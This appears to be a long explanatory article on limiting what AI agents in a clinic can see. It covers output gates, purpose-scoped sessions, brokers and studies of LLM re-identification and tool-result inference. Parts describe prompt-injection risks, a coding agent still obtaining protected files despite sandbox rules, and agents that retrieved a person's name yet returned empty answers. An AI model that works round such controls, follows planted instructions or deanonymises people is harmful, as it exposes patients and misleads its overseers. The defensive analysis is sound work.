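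Yuan, Shabani and Liu checked the accuracy of this method by having people examine 200 examples. The query results were correct in 94% of them, and the template's text was faithful to the results in 98%. They multiply the two to estimate that about 92% of summaries are factually correct. That is accurate enough for a draft, but the clinic's manager should check the figures before acting on them.

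Restricting the results a program returns is not enough if the program can send data elsewhere. For example, a program with internet access could post the patient table to a website. Pawlak and colleagues therefore run programs without direct network access and route any outside requests through a proxy with a list of approved services.

They also offer a simpler version in which the model doesn't write a program. Instead, it fills in a form:

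```
{ "groupBy": "Wildlife Species",
  "measures": { "strikes": "count", "cost": { "sum": "Cost Total $" } },
  "orderBy": "cost", "limit": 5 }
```

A function written by the developers carries out the model's request. The model is limited to what the function supports, but nothing it writes runs as code. Such a function would be enough to count missed appointments by department.

### Returning checked totals

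If the manager wants the agent to investigate why missed appointments rose, the agent has to see some results. DataSHIELD's rules are one example of how to check results automatically. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) explain in *DataSHIELD* that analysts can use only approved functions, which come in two types. An "assign" function creates something on the server, such as a filtered table, and returns only a status message. An "aggregate" function returns statistics if they pass the checks.

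By default, DataSHIELD refuses to return a table of counts if any non-empty cell represents fewer than three people. If only two patients missed oncology appointments, the analyst would not get the table of missed appointments by department. The institution that holds the data can change the threshold. Many use five or ten, while a study of a rare disease might have to set it to one, which removes the limit.

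Other rules block less obvious leaks. There is no function for printing data. Regression functions don't return each person's predicted value and error, which together would reveal the person's real value. The system blocks models with too many parameters for the number of people, and it doesn't list a column's categories if there are more than 40 or more categories than a third of the number of rows. The developers also check that error messages don't reveal data.

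These restrictions often have little effect on accuracy, because many statistical methods need only totals. Avraam and colleagues say that in most cases the results are mathematically identical to those from pooling all the data in one place.

An agent can also work from summary statistics instead of individual records. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that builds medical checklists from column descriptions and overall statistics. In a simulation of the process, an attacker tried to tell whether one patient's record had been swapped for another's, using either the agent's exchanges with its tools or the finished checklist. The attacker did about as well as guessing, scoring 0.501 and 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Stronger attacks might do better, and the paper offers no formal privacy guarantee.

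DataSHIELD also leaves some of this risk in place. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* explains that DataSHIELD's protection depends on users being "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the rules but may learn what they can from the answers. A malicious analyst could combine unusual calculations to recover some individual data. The servers log every analysis, so the institution could identify the analyst and withdraw their access.

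That deterrent works less well on an agent, which has no career to lose and can try far more queries than a person. A clinic that borrows DataSHIELD's rules should also limit the number of queries, because an agent can sometimes work out a withheld value by combining permitted totals.

### Allowing only predefined tools

*InData* (Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) bans agent-written code. Its agents analyse tables using 100 fixed tools, most of which do one simple thing, such as calculating an average. A tool that produces a table saves it to a file and returns only the file's name, which the agent can pass to the next tool. The researchers removed tools that return individual rows or a value for each row.

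They tested 15 models on 2,063 questions, some of which took more than 25 steps. These are four of the models, with the share of questions each answered correctly:

| Model | Easy: code / tools | Hard: code / tools |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8% / 97.3% | 94.0% / 69.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 97.5% / 93.4% | 84.9% / 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% / 69.8% | 81.7% / 46.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.4% / 65.5% | 46.9% / 7.5% |

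With fixed tools, the best model did almost as well as with code on easy questions but lost 24 percentage points on hard ones. The comparison favours code because Karthikeyan K and colleagues kept only questions for which programs from at least four of five models ran and all the answers agreed, and because the models writing code also saw five real rows. Newer models may cope better with long chains of tools.

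A model can also write a program as a plan and carry out its steps with the tools instead of running it. On hard questions, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 69.6% to 74.9% when it was given a correct program and five sample rows as hints. A clinic would have to invent the sample rows to keep real patient data out of the model's context.

The main weakness of this gate is that a harmless-looking tool can still return one person's data. For example, the tool for finding a maximum would reveal the oldest patient's age. Karthikeyan K and colleagues describe no minimum group size, so an agent could filter the table down to one patient and ask for the average. They also shorten error messages to 500 characters to reduce leaks, but a sensitive note such as "ring 555-0199 after chemo" is only 25 characters long and would still fit. They recognise that many aggregate answers can reveal sensitive data,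 and recommend running the model locally for highly confidential work.

### Choosing a gate for the clinic

A fixed set of tools controls which calculations the agent can run, and a check on totals controls which results it can see. DataSHIELD uses both, and a clinic can too:

| Output gate | What the agent can do | Main remaining leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing returns | Write programs and report templates | The description of the data |
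| Only checked totals return | Choose its next analysis from earlier results | Totals that reveal more in combination |
| Only predefined tools run | Answer simple questions reliably, and long ones less so | Tools that return a single person's value |

A clinic can have an agent count missed appointments by department without showing it the records or the results. The clinic can give the agent the column names and a list of departments, and let it test its program on invented appointments. The clinic then runs the finished program on the real records, using a machine without internet access. It sends the resulting table to the manager and tells the agent only that the program has finished.

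If the manager then asks why the number rose, the clinic can let the gate release counts of at least ten patients, broken down by department, month and whether the patient received a reminder. It should leave diagnosis out of the breakdown, because a large count doesn't protect anyone if every patient in the group has the same illness.

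## How is a session limited to one purpose?

An output gate checks results after a program has run on the data. In a purpose-scoped session, the clinic decides in advance what to allow, and the software loads only the data and tools needed for the declared purpose.

### From a declared purpose to a running session

The clinic first writes a table of purposes and what each one allows:

| Purpose | Data the agent may read | Tools | What the clinic keeps afterwards |
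|---|---|---|---|
| Send reminders | Tomorrow's appointment numbers, times and departments | Send a reminder for an appointment number | Appointment numbers whose reminders failed |
| Rebook a missed appointment | That appointment and the department's free slots | Offer a slot, book a slot | The new appointment number |
| Answer a complaint | That complaint, with references for names and phone numbers | Save a draft reply | The draft |

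The software then uses the table to open and close each session:

```
OPEN(purpose):
    rule  = purpose_table[purpose], or stop if there is none
    data  = only the rows and fields in rule
    tools = only the tools in rule
    notes = only notes kept from earlier sessions with this purpose
    start the agent with data, tools and notes

CLOSE(session):
    keep only what rule lists for keeping
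    delete the context, the working files and the registry
```

The data and the tools have to come from the same row of the table. If the reminder agent had a general tool for querying the database, it could fetch everything the software had left out.

When a patient replies to a reminder and asks for another date, the software should open a separate rebooking session for that appointment and leave the reminder session unchanged. If it added the rebooking data and tools to the reminder session instead, that session would gradually collect the data for every purpose that came up.

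If the agent can save free text when a session closes, it might write "oncology patient, very upset, ring the daughter", and the next day's agent would read it. The clinic can prevent this by keeping only an appointment number and a status from a fixed list, and deleting the rest. This limits what one session can pass to the next, although someone who sees the answers from many sessions may still be able to combine them.

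### The legal principle and its weak point

Data-protection law already ties data to a purpose. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*CHAPTER II Principles*) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. The data minimisation principle in the same article restricts the data to what those purposes require. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, an organisation must also tell people the purpose when it obtains their data. The Commission also lists storage limitation, which corresponds to deleting a session's data when the work is done.

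Article 5 of the GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies certain safeguards. A clinic covered by the GDPR can therefore probably use records it collected for treatment to count missed appointments, but it still has to limit the data to what the count requires.

Purpose limits can fail because the organisation words the purpose itself. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, observe that companies tend to choose broad purposes such as "improving services", which could justify collecting almost anything. Agents make broad purposes more tempting because their tasks are open-ended. The UK's data regulator has also raised this risk, according to WiredGov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI*.

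Kochar and colleagues would tie the limit to the task the user has authorised. For the clinic, "send reminders for tomorrow's appointments" is a useful purpose, but "manage appointments" is too broad because someone could argue that it requires the whole patient record.

Even with a narrow task, it can be hard to tell which data a request in ordinary language requires. Data the agent reads for one step stays in its context during later steps. Operators also often grant broad tools because they can't predict what the agent will need. For reminders, the clinic avoids most of these problems because the job is the same every day. They are much harder to avoid with an assistant that accepts any request from any staff member.

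### Hippocratic databases

Database researchers worked out how to restrict data to permitted purposes long before language-model agents existed. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a database should store the permitted purposes alongside the data. The name comes from the Hippocratic Oath, in which physicians promise to keep what they learn from patients confidential.

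"Hippocratic Databases" gives the example of an online bookshop called Mississippi. For each purpose, the shop lists the fields it needs, who may use them, and how long it will keep them. When a customer buys a book, the shipping program may read the address and the payment program may read the card number, but neither may read both.

Every query to the database includes a purpose. Before running it, the database checks that the user is authorized for that purpose and that the purpose covers every field in the query. While the query runs, the database leaves out the records of customers who did not agree to the purpose. A query for book recommendations would include Bob, who agreed to receive them, but not Alice, who agreed to the use of her data only for her purchase.

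These checks can't stop an authorised person from misusing data under an authorised purpose. Suppose Mallory, who works in customer service, tries to steal every customer's email address. Customer service staff look up email addresses all day, so her query passes. Agrawal and colleagues therefore add a check on the results, which compares each query with the usual pattern for that user and purpose. If customer service normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, and only for unfinished orders, Mallory's query stands out. The clinic could use the same check to stop a reminder session that requests 5,000 appointments on a day when only 200 are scheduled.

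The database deletes data once every purpose for keeping it has expired. For example, it deletes Alice's order after a month but keeps Bob's for ten years because he agreed to recommendations. Agrawal and colleagues warn that complete deletion is difficult because copies remain in logs and in the saved states that databases use to recover from failures. Agents make deletion harder by also leaving copies in transcripts, summaries and notes.

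They also propose checking whether a purpose requires all the detail provided for it. If the shop only queries whether a customer has children, it doesn't need to store how many. Similarly, a clinic whose reminders include fasting instructions could tell the agent whether the patient needs to fast instead of naming the blood test.

All this was a design sketch, without a working system or measurements, but it contains most of what a purpose-scoped session needs.

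### How does the system know the purpose?

In 2008, Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, developed the idea further. They arrange purposes in a tree, so that "administration" might include both "reminders" and "billing". Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. The data is available for these purposes:

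A↓ − P↕

A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. P↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

Suppose a patient lets the clinic use her phone number for administration but not for billing. A↓ is {administration, reminders, billing}, and P↕ contains billing, administration, and the top of the tree, "any purpose". Removing P↕ from A↓ leaves only reminders. The formula also removes the purposes above billing so that a program can't get around the prohibition by declaring the broader purpose "administration".

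The system still has to find out the purpose of each request. It can ask the user, but that works only if the user is completely trustworthy. It can register each program with a fixed purpose, which suits a small program with one job but not a complex one that uses data for several purposes. Or it can infer the purpose from the circumstances. If someone in the shipping department looks up an address during working hours, the purpose is probably shipping. Byun and Li point out that such inferences may be difficult to make both accurately and efficiently.

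The user adds a purpose to the query, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`, and the system checks whether the user's role permits that purpose. The permission can depend on further conditions. For example, it might cover only the email marketing staff who send service updates, and only between nine and five.

This check is weaker when an agent writes the queries, because the agent also states the purpose. A planted instruction could make it declare a different purpose, and the role check would not catch this if the agent were using the account of a doctor who is allowed to access data for almost any reason.

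The declaration should therefore come from outside the agent. At the clinic, the scheduling program that starts the reminder job each afternoon can declare the purpose, and the agent cannot change it. This is the method of registering a program with a fixed purpose. Its usual weakness doesn't matter here, because the clinic has narrowed the job to one purpose.

### Snowflake's limit on the whole session

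Snowflake, a company that hosts databases, gives an agent all of its user's privileges by default. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes how to limit these privileges, so that the agent can do only what both the user's roles and the limit allow. An administrator can set the limit for everyone or for particular users, a user can restrict a single chat, and an application can attach a limit to the access token it uses to connect. If several limits apply, the agent must stay within all of them.

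The scope has no field for a purpose. It restricts privileges, databases and roles, so the clinic has to translate its purpose into those terms. It could create a separate schema (a named part of a database) containing only a view of tomorrow's appointments with the three permitted columns. The scope for the reminder agent would then be short:

```
privilege_scopes:
  allowed_privileges:
    - privileges: [data read]
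      schemas: [CLINIC_DB.REMINDERS]
```

Snowflake blocks anything that the scope doesn't list, so the agent can't read the patient table, even if it is working for a receptionist who can.

The database enforces the scope, and nobody can loosen it from inside the session. An administrator can edit a named scope from outside, and the change applies from the next request, even in open sessions. This is useful if the clinic discovers that it has allowed too much.

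The administrator's scope applies only when Snowflake detects that an agent is active. Currently, it usually doesn't detect agents that connect through its ordinary programming interfaces with a standard key or personal access token. Such an agent would have the user's full access, and the clinic might not notice. The clinic should therefore test the scope through the connection the agent will use. A scope attached to an application's token avoids this problem because it applies to every session the token opens.

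The clinic should also be careful about letting the agent run stored programs. Some run with their owner's privileges, so an agent that is only allowed to read data could use one to change it.

An administrator's scope applies again in the next agent session, but a user's restriction on one chat ends with that chat. Neither affects what the agent has already saved in its notes. If the agent recorded a diagnosis yesterday under a broad scope, today's narrower scope won't remove it.

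### Permission for a single request

A fixed scope suits a job that is the same every day, but when staff ask an assistant for something different each time, the purpose has to come from the request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns each request into a short-lived permission called an intent certificate.

Suppose a receptionist asks for a summary of this week's cancellations, using an agent whose account can read, export and delete appointments. The gateway issues a certificate for reading and summarising this week's records, and hides the export and delete tools from the agent. It also checks each tool call, because the agent could still use a permitted tool to request last year's records. Only the user's message can create a permission. An attachment containing the words "export all records" may mislead the agent, but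 it should not add exporting to the certificate.

The certificate can only remove permissions that the account already has:

tools available = tools the account allows ∩ tools the certificate allows

A faulty certificate can therefore never give the agent more access than its account allows, but it can give the agent more than the user asked for. Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates for 55 requests each. The models identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact limits on the data in only 18% to 58%. For example, a model can easily tell that "summarise this week's cancellations" means reading, but has more trouble stating precisely which records the phrase covers.

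Zhu and Wang then ran the whole system on synthetic tasks. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the agents completed no unsafe actions. However, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which a person could later have approved by mistake.

In 108 trials with legitimate requests, the agents completed no tasks outright. They produced a draft for review in 36 trials, and most of the others failed because the agent wrote a malformed tool call. The agents also took no unsafe actions, but that is easy to achieve in a system that finishes nothing by itself. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the same trials with stricter certificate checks, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but useful drafts fell from 36 to 15.

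None of the three models is recent, and a stronger one would probably write better tool calls and certificates. For now, the results support using certificates to further restrict a carefully chosen account, but give a clinic little reason to rely on certificates alone.

In this design, the user declares the purpose by making a request, software interprets the request, and the gateway enforces that interpretation. The certificate expires after a set time. Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step of a longer job, such as one for finding duplicate records and another for deleting the record the user chooses. The permission doesn't carry over to the next session, but drafts awaiting approval do.

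Records the agent read for one request are still in its context during the next. To keep purposes apart, the clinic would have to start each request with a fresh context as well as a new certificate.

### Keeping old memories out of a new session

An agent with long-term memory can bring old data into a fresh context. Liu and Ding (2026) tested a filter for such memories in *What to Admit and How to Present*. They focused on memories that distort an answer or don't belong in it, not on secrets. For example, an assistant may remember that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013, which is irrelevant when the user asks for help with a CV.

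When the user asks a question, the software retrieves the memories that seem most relevant. A model reads them with the question and labels each one, for instance as a preference or an unverified belief. Fixed code then uses the labels to decide which memories may enter the prompt. The excluded memories remain in the store, and the software may retrieve them again for the next question.

Liu and Ding measured how often answers used memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. On 200 test questions, one version of the filter reduced the rate from 44.0% to 14.5% with Qwen3.7-Max and from 37.0% to 22.5% with Kimi-K2.6. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from 64.0% to 70.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

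Another of their experiments compares withholding memories from the model with instructing it how to use them. In the first condition, all the memories stayed in the prompt, with notes on how much each should influence the answer and an instruction to acknowledge them without adopting them. The model used unrelated memories in 42.5% of its answers. When the software removed the memories with low influence scores and left everything else the same, the rate fell to 25.0%. Instructions alone left many failures, as did the protective prompts tested by Goel and Gurevych.

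The filter also removed useful memories. On a separate set of 300 questions, the share of answers that failed to apply a relevant preference rose from 14.7% to between 20.0% and 22.3%, depending on the version.

A clinic couldn't use this filter unchanged to protect patient data. The labelling model reads every retrieved memory, including those it excludes, so it might have to run on the clinic's own machines. The model also misses subtle restrictions. In one test, the system blocked only 8% of the memory items it should have restricted, and treated 56% as ordinary background.

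In this design, the model infers the purpose from the question rather than relying on a declared one. Byun and Li warned that such inferences are hard to get right.

The clinic can use a simpler method, because it already knows the purpose of each session. Its software can label each note with the purpose of the session that produced it, and load only the notes whose label matches the current session's purpose. A note from a complaint session then never reaches a reminder session, however relevant it may seem. The clinic can also give each purpose an expiry date and delete the notes for that purpose on that date.

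### Handing work to another agent

An agent may pass part of its job to a second agent that normally has broader access. Suppose the reminder agent needs an appointment reminder in Polish and asks a translation agent that usually works on medical letters. The translation agent shouldn't be able to open the patient's letters while it translates the reminder.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that restrictions can tighten but never loosen when one agent calls another. The second agent gets only the tools that both agents may use, and its memory access can't be wider than the first agent's. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. Because the system didn't intervene in about one violation in twenty, the clinic should also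 block both agents from data that neither needs.

### When the compiler must read what the agent may not

The clinic can leave diagnoses out of a reminder session because nothing in the session needs them. In other jobs, one of the agent's own tools has to read the forbidden data.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a coding agent that works on a flow solver, a program that simulates the motion of fluids. Such solvers often contain a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. These may be unpublished, and some come with licences that forbid the group from sharing the algorithms. If the agent reads the source files for these models, their contents go into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, has to read those files to build the solver.

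Roy therefore wanted a rule that lets the compiler, but not the agent, read these files. Ordinary controls can't express this. A rule about paths can block access to a file, but it doesn't distinguish between the programs that might open it. A rule about commands checks the text of the agent's command, which doesn't reliably show which program will read the file or where the contents will go.

User accounts don't help either, because the agent starts the compiler and both run under the same account. If the group blocks the files for that account, the build fails. If the group makes an exception for the compiler, the agent can exploit it, because the agent decides how to run the compiler.

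The problem resembles the one Byun and Li described. The group can write the rule into the agent's instructions, but it must then trust the agent to follow it. The group can also approve the build as a program with a fixed purpose, but a build is complex and can do many different things with a file.

Roy used a container, a list of forbidden commands and paths, and a sandbox, but even with all three, the agent could still obtain the protected files. The list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. Rules of this kind also blocked harmless work. In 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks, the agent had combined several commands, and one forbidden command stopped the rest from running.

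SELinux, a Linux security system, can let one program read a file while refusing another. Installing an SELinux policy requires administrator rights on the host machine, which Roy did not have. The policy would also control only which programs can open the file, so the compiler's output would still go back to the agent.

### A trusted broker

An ordinary user can come close to Roy's rule by taking the build out of the agent's hands. The group moves the protected files to a second user account that the agent can't access. A broker, which is a trusted program running under that account, then does the building:

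```
the agent sends the broker a revision number of its own code
the broker fetches that revision
the broker builds it with the protected files, using a fixed recipe
the broker filters the compiler's output
the agent receives the filtered reply
```

The agent must not be able to edit the recipe, because whoever controls the recipe controls what the build does with the files. For the same reason, the agent can send only a revision number and can't add options.

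The clinic's messaging tool works in much the same way. It returns "delivered" or "failed", which is all the reminder agent needs because the agent isn't expected to fix anything.

A coding agent needs a more informative reply. It edits the code, builds it, reads the compiler's errors and corrects its edits, and Roy says this loop is the reason for using an agent. But a compiler error may quote the rejected line, so a broker that forwards the error may reveal a line of a protected file. If the broker replies only "pass" or "fail", the agent has to guess what went wrong. The filter is therefore the part of the broker that protects the files, and making it stricter also makes the agent worse at fixing its mistakes.

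The size of this loss probably depends on the task. Necula's agent did just as well without error messages, but each of its programs answered only one question. An agent that has changed several parts of a large solver, and learns only that the build failed, has much less information for finding the cause.

A reasonable compromise would be to return full errors for files the agent wrote and only "error in a protected file" for the others. An error in the agent's own file might still mention a name from a protected one, so a person should review what the filter lets through.

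Roy recommends the broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. If the group is still developing the protected models, the broker takes away the help the group wanted from the agent. Somebody also has to maintain the recipe, because the agent no longer can. Roy still lets the agent read compiler errors and accepts that they may reveal some protected lines.

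The finished program can also reveal something about the protected files, because it contains the numerical constants from the models and may contain the names of routines and files. The group can remove the names but not the constants. Leaving the constants in may be acceptable to a group that already distributes compiled copies of its solver. A group that wants to keep them secret would have to let the broker run the tests as well, and return only the results that the agent needs.

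## What can an agent infer from what it is still shown?

The clinic's reminder agent can't read diagnoses, but it can guess what is probably wrong with a patient from an appointment listed as "10:00, oncology". The agent that answers complaints sees references in place of names and phone numbers, but the details in a complaint can still identify the person who wrote it, for example as the head teacher of a village school who broke a hip at the summer fair.

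The clinic hides the diagnosis and the name, but the details it leaves visible still let the reminder agent infer a hidden fact about a patient and the complaint agent infer who the patient is.

### Details that identify people in combination

A quasi-identifier is a detail that may single someone out when combined with other details but doesn't by itself, as Charpentier and Lison (2025) explain in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*. Age, sex, postcode and occupation are common examples.

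In 2000, Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the seminal result in the field. A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents, each equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 84% of them will have one that no other resident has.

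Researchers often measure this risk by counting the people who fit everything an observer knows. The count is called *k*, and a *k* of 1 means that only one person fits. If someone can link several visits by the same patient, the count includes only people who fit all of them:

k = |M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ Mₜ|

Here M₁ is the set of people who fit the facts from the first visit, M₂ the set for the second, and so on. Hundreds of people might fit the facts from each visit, while only two or three fit the facts from all of them.

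*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to emergency-department records. A model inside the hospital handled each case and consulted more capable outside models, which could request further details. In one example, the facts in the messages matched only nine of the 205,504 patients in a register. With Gemma 4 12B as the local model and an ordinary delegation method, linking each patient's visits left ten or fewer candidates for 92% of patients.

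The calculation assumes that the observer has the register to compare against. A model provider normally wouldn't have it, but an agent with access to the clinic's patient list would.

### Where the missing information comes from

An agent can make inferences from the text in its context, what the model learned in training, and whatever it can look up.

An agent can often infer hidden details from the remaining text alone, as Ma and colleagues' test of masked texts showed. It may also use the model's background knowledge to link a drug to the illness it treats, or a description of a career to a well-known person. With a search tool, it might find the local newspaper's report on the summer fair.

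The clinic can edit the text and take away the search tool, but it can't remove what the model already knows.

### The interviews Anthropic published

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used models with web search to trace six of the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work to particular publications. Some of these were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

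Li told Anthropic about this, and it replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may settle consent, but it means nobody should treat this sort of redaction as protection.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names correct, though they had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain.

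*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs. The other interviews may not be safe. Without a list of the interviewees' real names, nobody can tell how many people the models missed or how well a defence would have worked.

### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li therefore created interviews with people whose identities they already knew. They found 822 people who had identified themselves in a Reddit forum where users invite questions about themselves, and had linked to public pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person about AI at work. The model replaced direct identifiers with indirect descriptions where it could, and reviewers redacted those that remained, including all personal names. People shown a mixture of these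 interviews and real ones told the two apart 49.3% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Wen and Li then told language models to identify the interviewees. They tested 15 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning setting, and web search turned on or off. With search on, an agent could make up to ten searches per interview, and the software removed any results from the original forum.

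The five best configurations identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees. They included two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. Without search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees, apparently from information in their training data, while GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, identified only 2.8%.

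These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because an answer counted as correct if any of the names in it was right. But the models' confidence ratings were often a good guide to which names were correct. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high or very high confidence.

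The models had more trouble finding the right page than recognising it. When the person's name appeared in the search results, they gave the correct answer 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of interviews. More reasoning helped with both. GPT-5 Mini identified 24.8% of interviewees at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.7% at a high one.

### What masking and instructions achieved

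Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews, all of which at least one configuration had previously identified. The first column below gives the average accuracy of 12 configurations, and the second gives the accuracy of whichever configuration did best:

| Defence | Average | Best | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Masking names and similar items with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
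| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% | 1.50% |
| Redacting passages chosen by a trained model | 35.1% | 55.9% | 2.64% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |
| Telling the agent to respect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% | none |

Kimi K3 still identified 85.3% of the interviewees after masking. A person's role, project and years of service can identify them as well as a name does, but the masker may not detect anything to mask in a sentence about these details.

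False details worked better and stopped every configuration on 44 of the 143 interviews. However, some of the reasoning models treated a mismatched detail as a transcription error and kept their candidate because the other details still matched. Falsifying the text would also be a serious drawback for a clinic investigating a complaint.

The privacy instruction led to the lowest average identification accuracy, but its effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped identifying anyone. Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified 50.3% of the interviewees, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

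The search records are more worrying, because 37% of the 989 responses that withheld a name under this instruction came from agents that had already retrieved the correct name. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name but retrieved the correct name for 62% of the interviews. One agent made eight searches, two of which contained the person's real name, received eight pages about that person, and then returned an empty list.

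That empty list would be a success if the clinic only wanted to stop the agent from telling other people who a patient is. But if the agent itself isn't allowed to know, the breach has already happened, because the name is in its context. The search company has also received a query containing the name. A check of the final answer would miss both, so the clinic also has to examine the agent's searches and their results.

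Withholding a name also doesn't always hide the person's identity. In 58% of the responses without a name, the agent still described the interviewee in detail, for instance by giving their occupation, institution and field of research.

### How far these results apply to patients

The models in Wen and Li's tests were told to identify people, an instruction the clinic would never give its complaint agent. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes link people to their identities during harmless tasks without being asked, and do so more often when asked. Wen and Li's rates are therefore better evidence of whether agents can identify people than of how often they would do so unprompted.

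The interviewees were also unusually easy to find, because all of them had public pages about their work. Averaged over the configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer, subject and publications are all indexed online and together identify one person. Most patients have left less information online than a professor.

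The agent can also identify the wrong person. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. If a complaint agent saved the wrong name in its notes, the clinic could discuss one patient's treatment with another.

### Conclusions that no single tool result contains

An agent with several tools can also piece together a sensitive fact without leaving the organisation's own systems. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that combines harmless information from different tools and infers that someone is pregnant, although the person hasn't told anyone.

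Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, consists of ordinary office and personal tasks with this kind of trap. Let I be the user's request, o₁ to oₙ the tool results, and S the sensitive conclusion. Every task must satisfy two conditions:

- I and any single result oᵢ do not imply S
- I and all the results together do imply S

The user never asks for S, and the agent doesn't need to state it to complete the task.

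In the first version, from December 2025, eight models leaked the conclusion in 90.24% of cases on average. A later version tested six models on 300 tasks. They completed 98.1% of the tasks and leaked in 62.1%. GPT-5.2 leaked least, at 35.3%, and a version of Qwen3 leaked most, at 79.3%. The two averages come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that agents are improving.

The 62.1% combines two measures. In 31.0% of cases, the agent revealed the conclusion in its answer. Qiao and colleagues also asked each model afterwards whether the evidence was enough to infer the conclusion, and in 49.3% of cases the answer was yes. They count a yes as a leak even if the agent's original answer didn't mention the conclusion. The question itself may have prompted some of these inferences, so the 49.3% doesn't show how often an agent had already made the connection. It does show that the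 context often contained enough evidence to infer the conclusion, which is what matters to a clinic that wants to keep the conclusion from the agent altogether.

Qiao and colleagues then tried three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 62.1% |
| Check that each flow of information suits its social context | 91.6% | 56.3% |
| Use only necessary tools, and don't connect results from different tools | 85.5% | 25.1% |
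| Have three imagined reviewers approve the draft | 96.1% | 38.5% |

Forbidding the agent from connecting results worked best, but it made the agent fail more tasks, since many tasks require doing so. A leak rate of one in four is still far too high for an inadmissible category.

Qiao and colleagues tested whether removing the tools a task doesn't need, as a purpose-scoped session could, reduces leakage. It made no clear difference with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B on the current version of TOP-Bench, which has 1,000 tasks. The benchmark deliberately puts the revealing pieces in the same tool results as the information needed for the task.

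A purpose-scoped session also limits the fields in each result, which can remove some of these pieces. For example, an agent looking for a free time in a doctor's calendar needs the doctor's busy times but not the appointment titles. If two necessary results reveal something sensitive only when combined, the clinic can process them in separate sessions and use ordinary code to join the outputs.

### Removing what an attacker would use

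Masking fails because it looks for fixed categories, so a better approach is to find and remove the details that would identify the person. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system that does this in three steps. First, a model with web search works out which details in an interview could identify the speaker. Next, another model repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details, and the software marks every passage that changed. Finally, a model writes several replacements for the marked passages, and the software chooses the version that reveals the least, breaking ties by how much information is lost.

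Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that agents had previously traced to a particular person or small group. Three searching models attacked the rewritten texts. The last column gives the share of information that survived, measured by whether a reader could still recover facts about the speaker together with what the speaker said:

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
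|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| An earlier system that rewrites text to prevent inference | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

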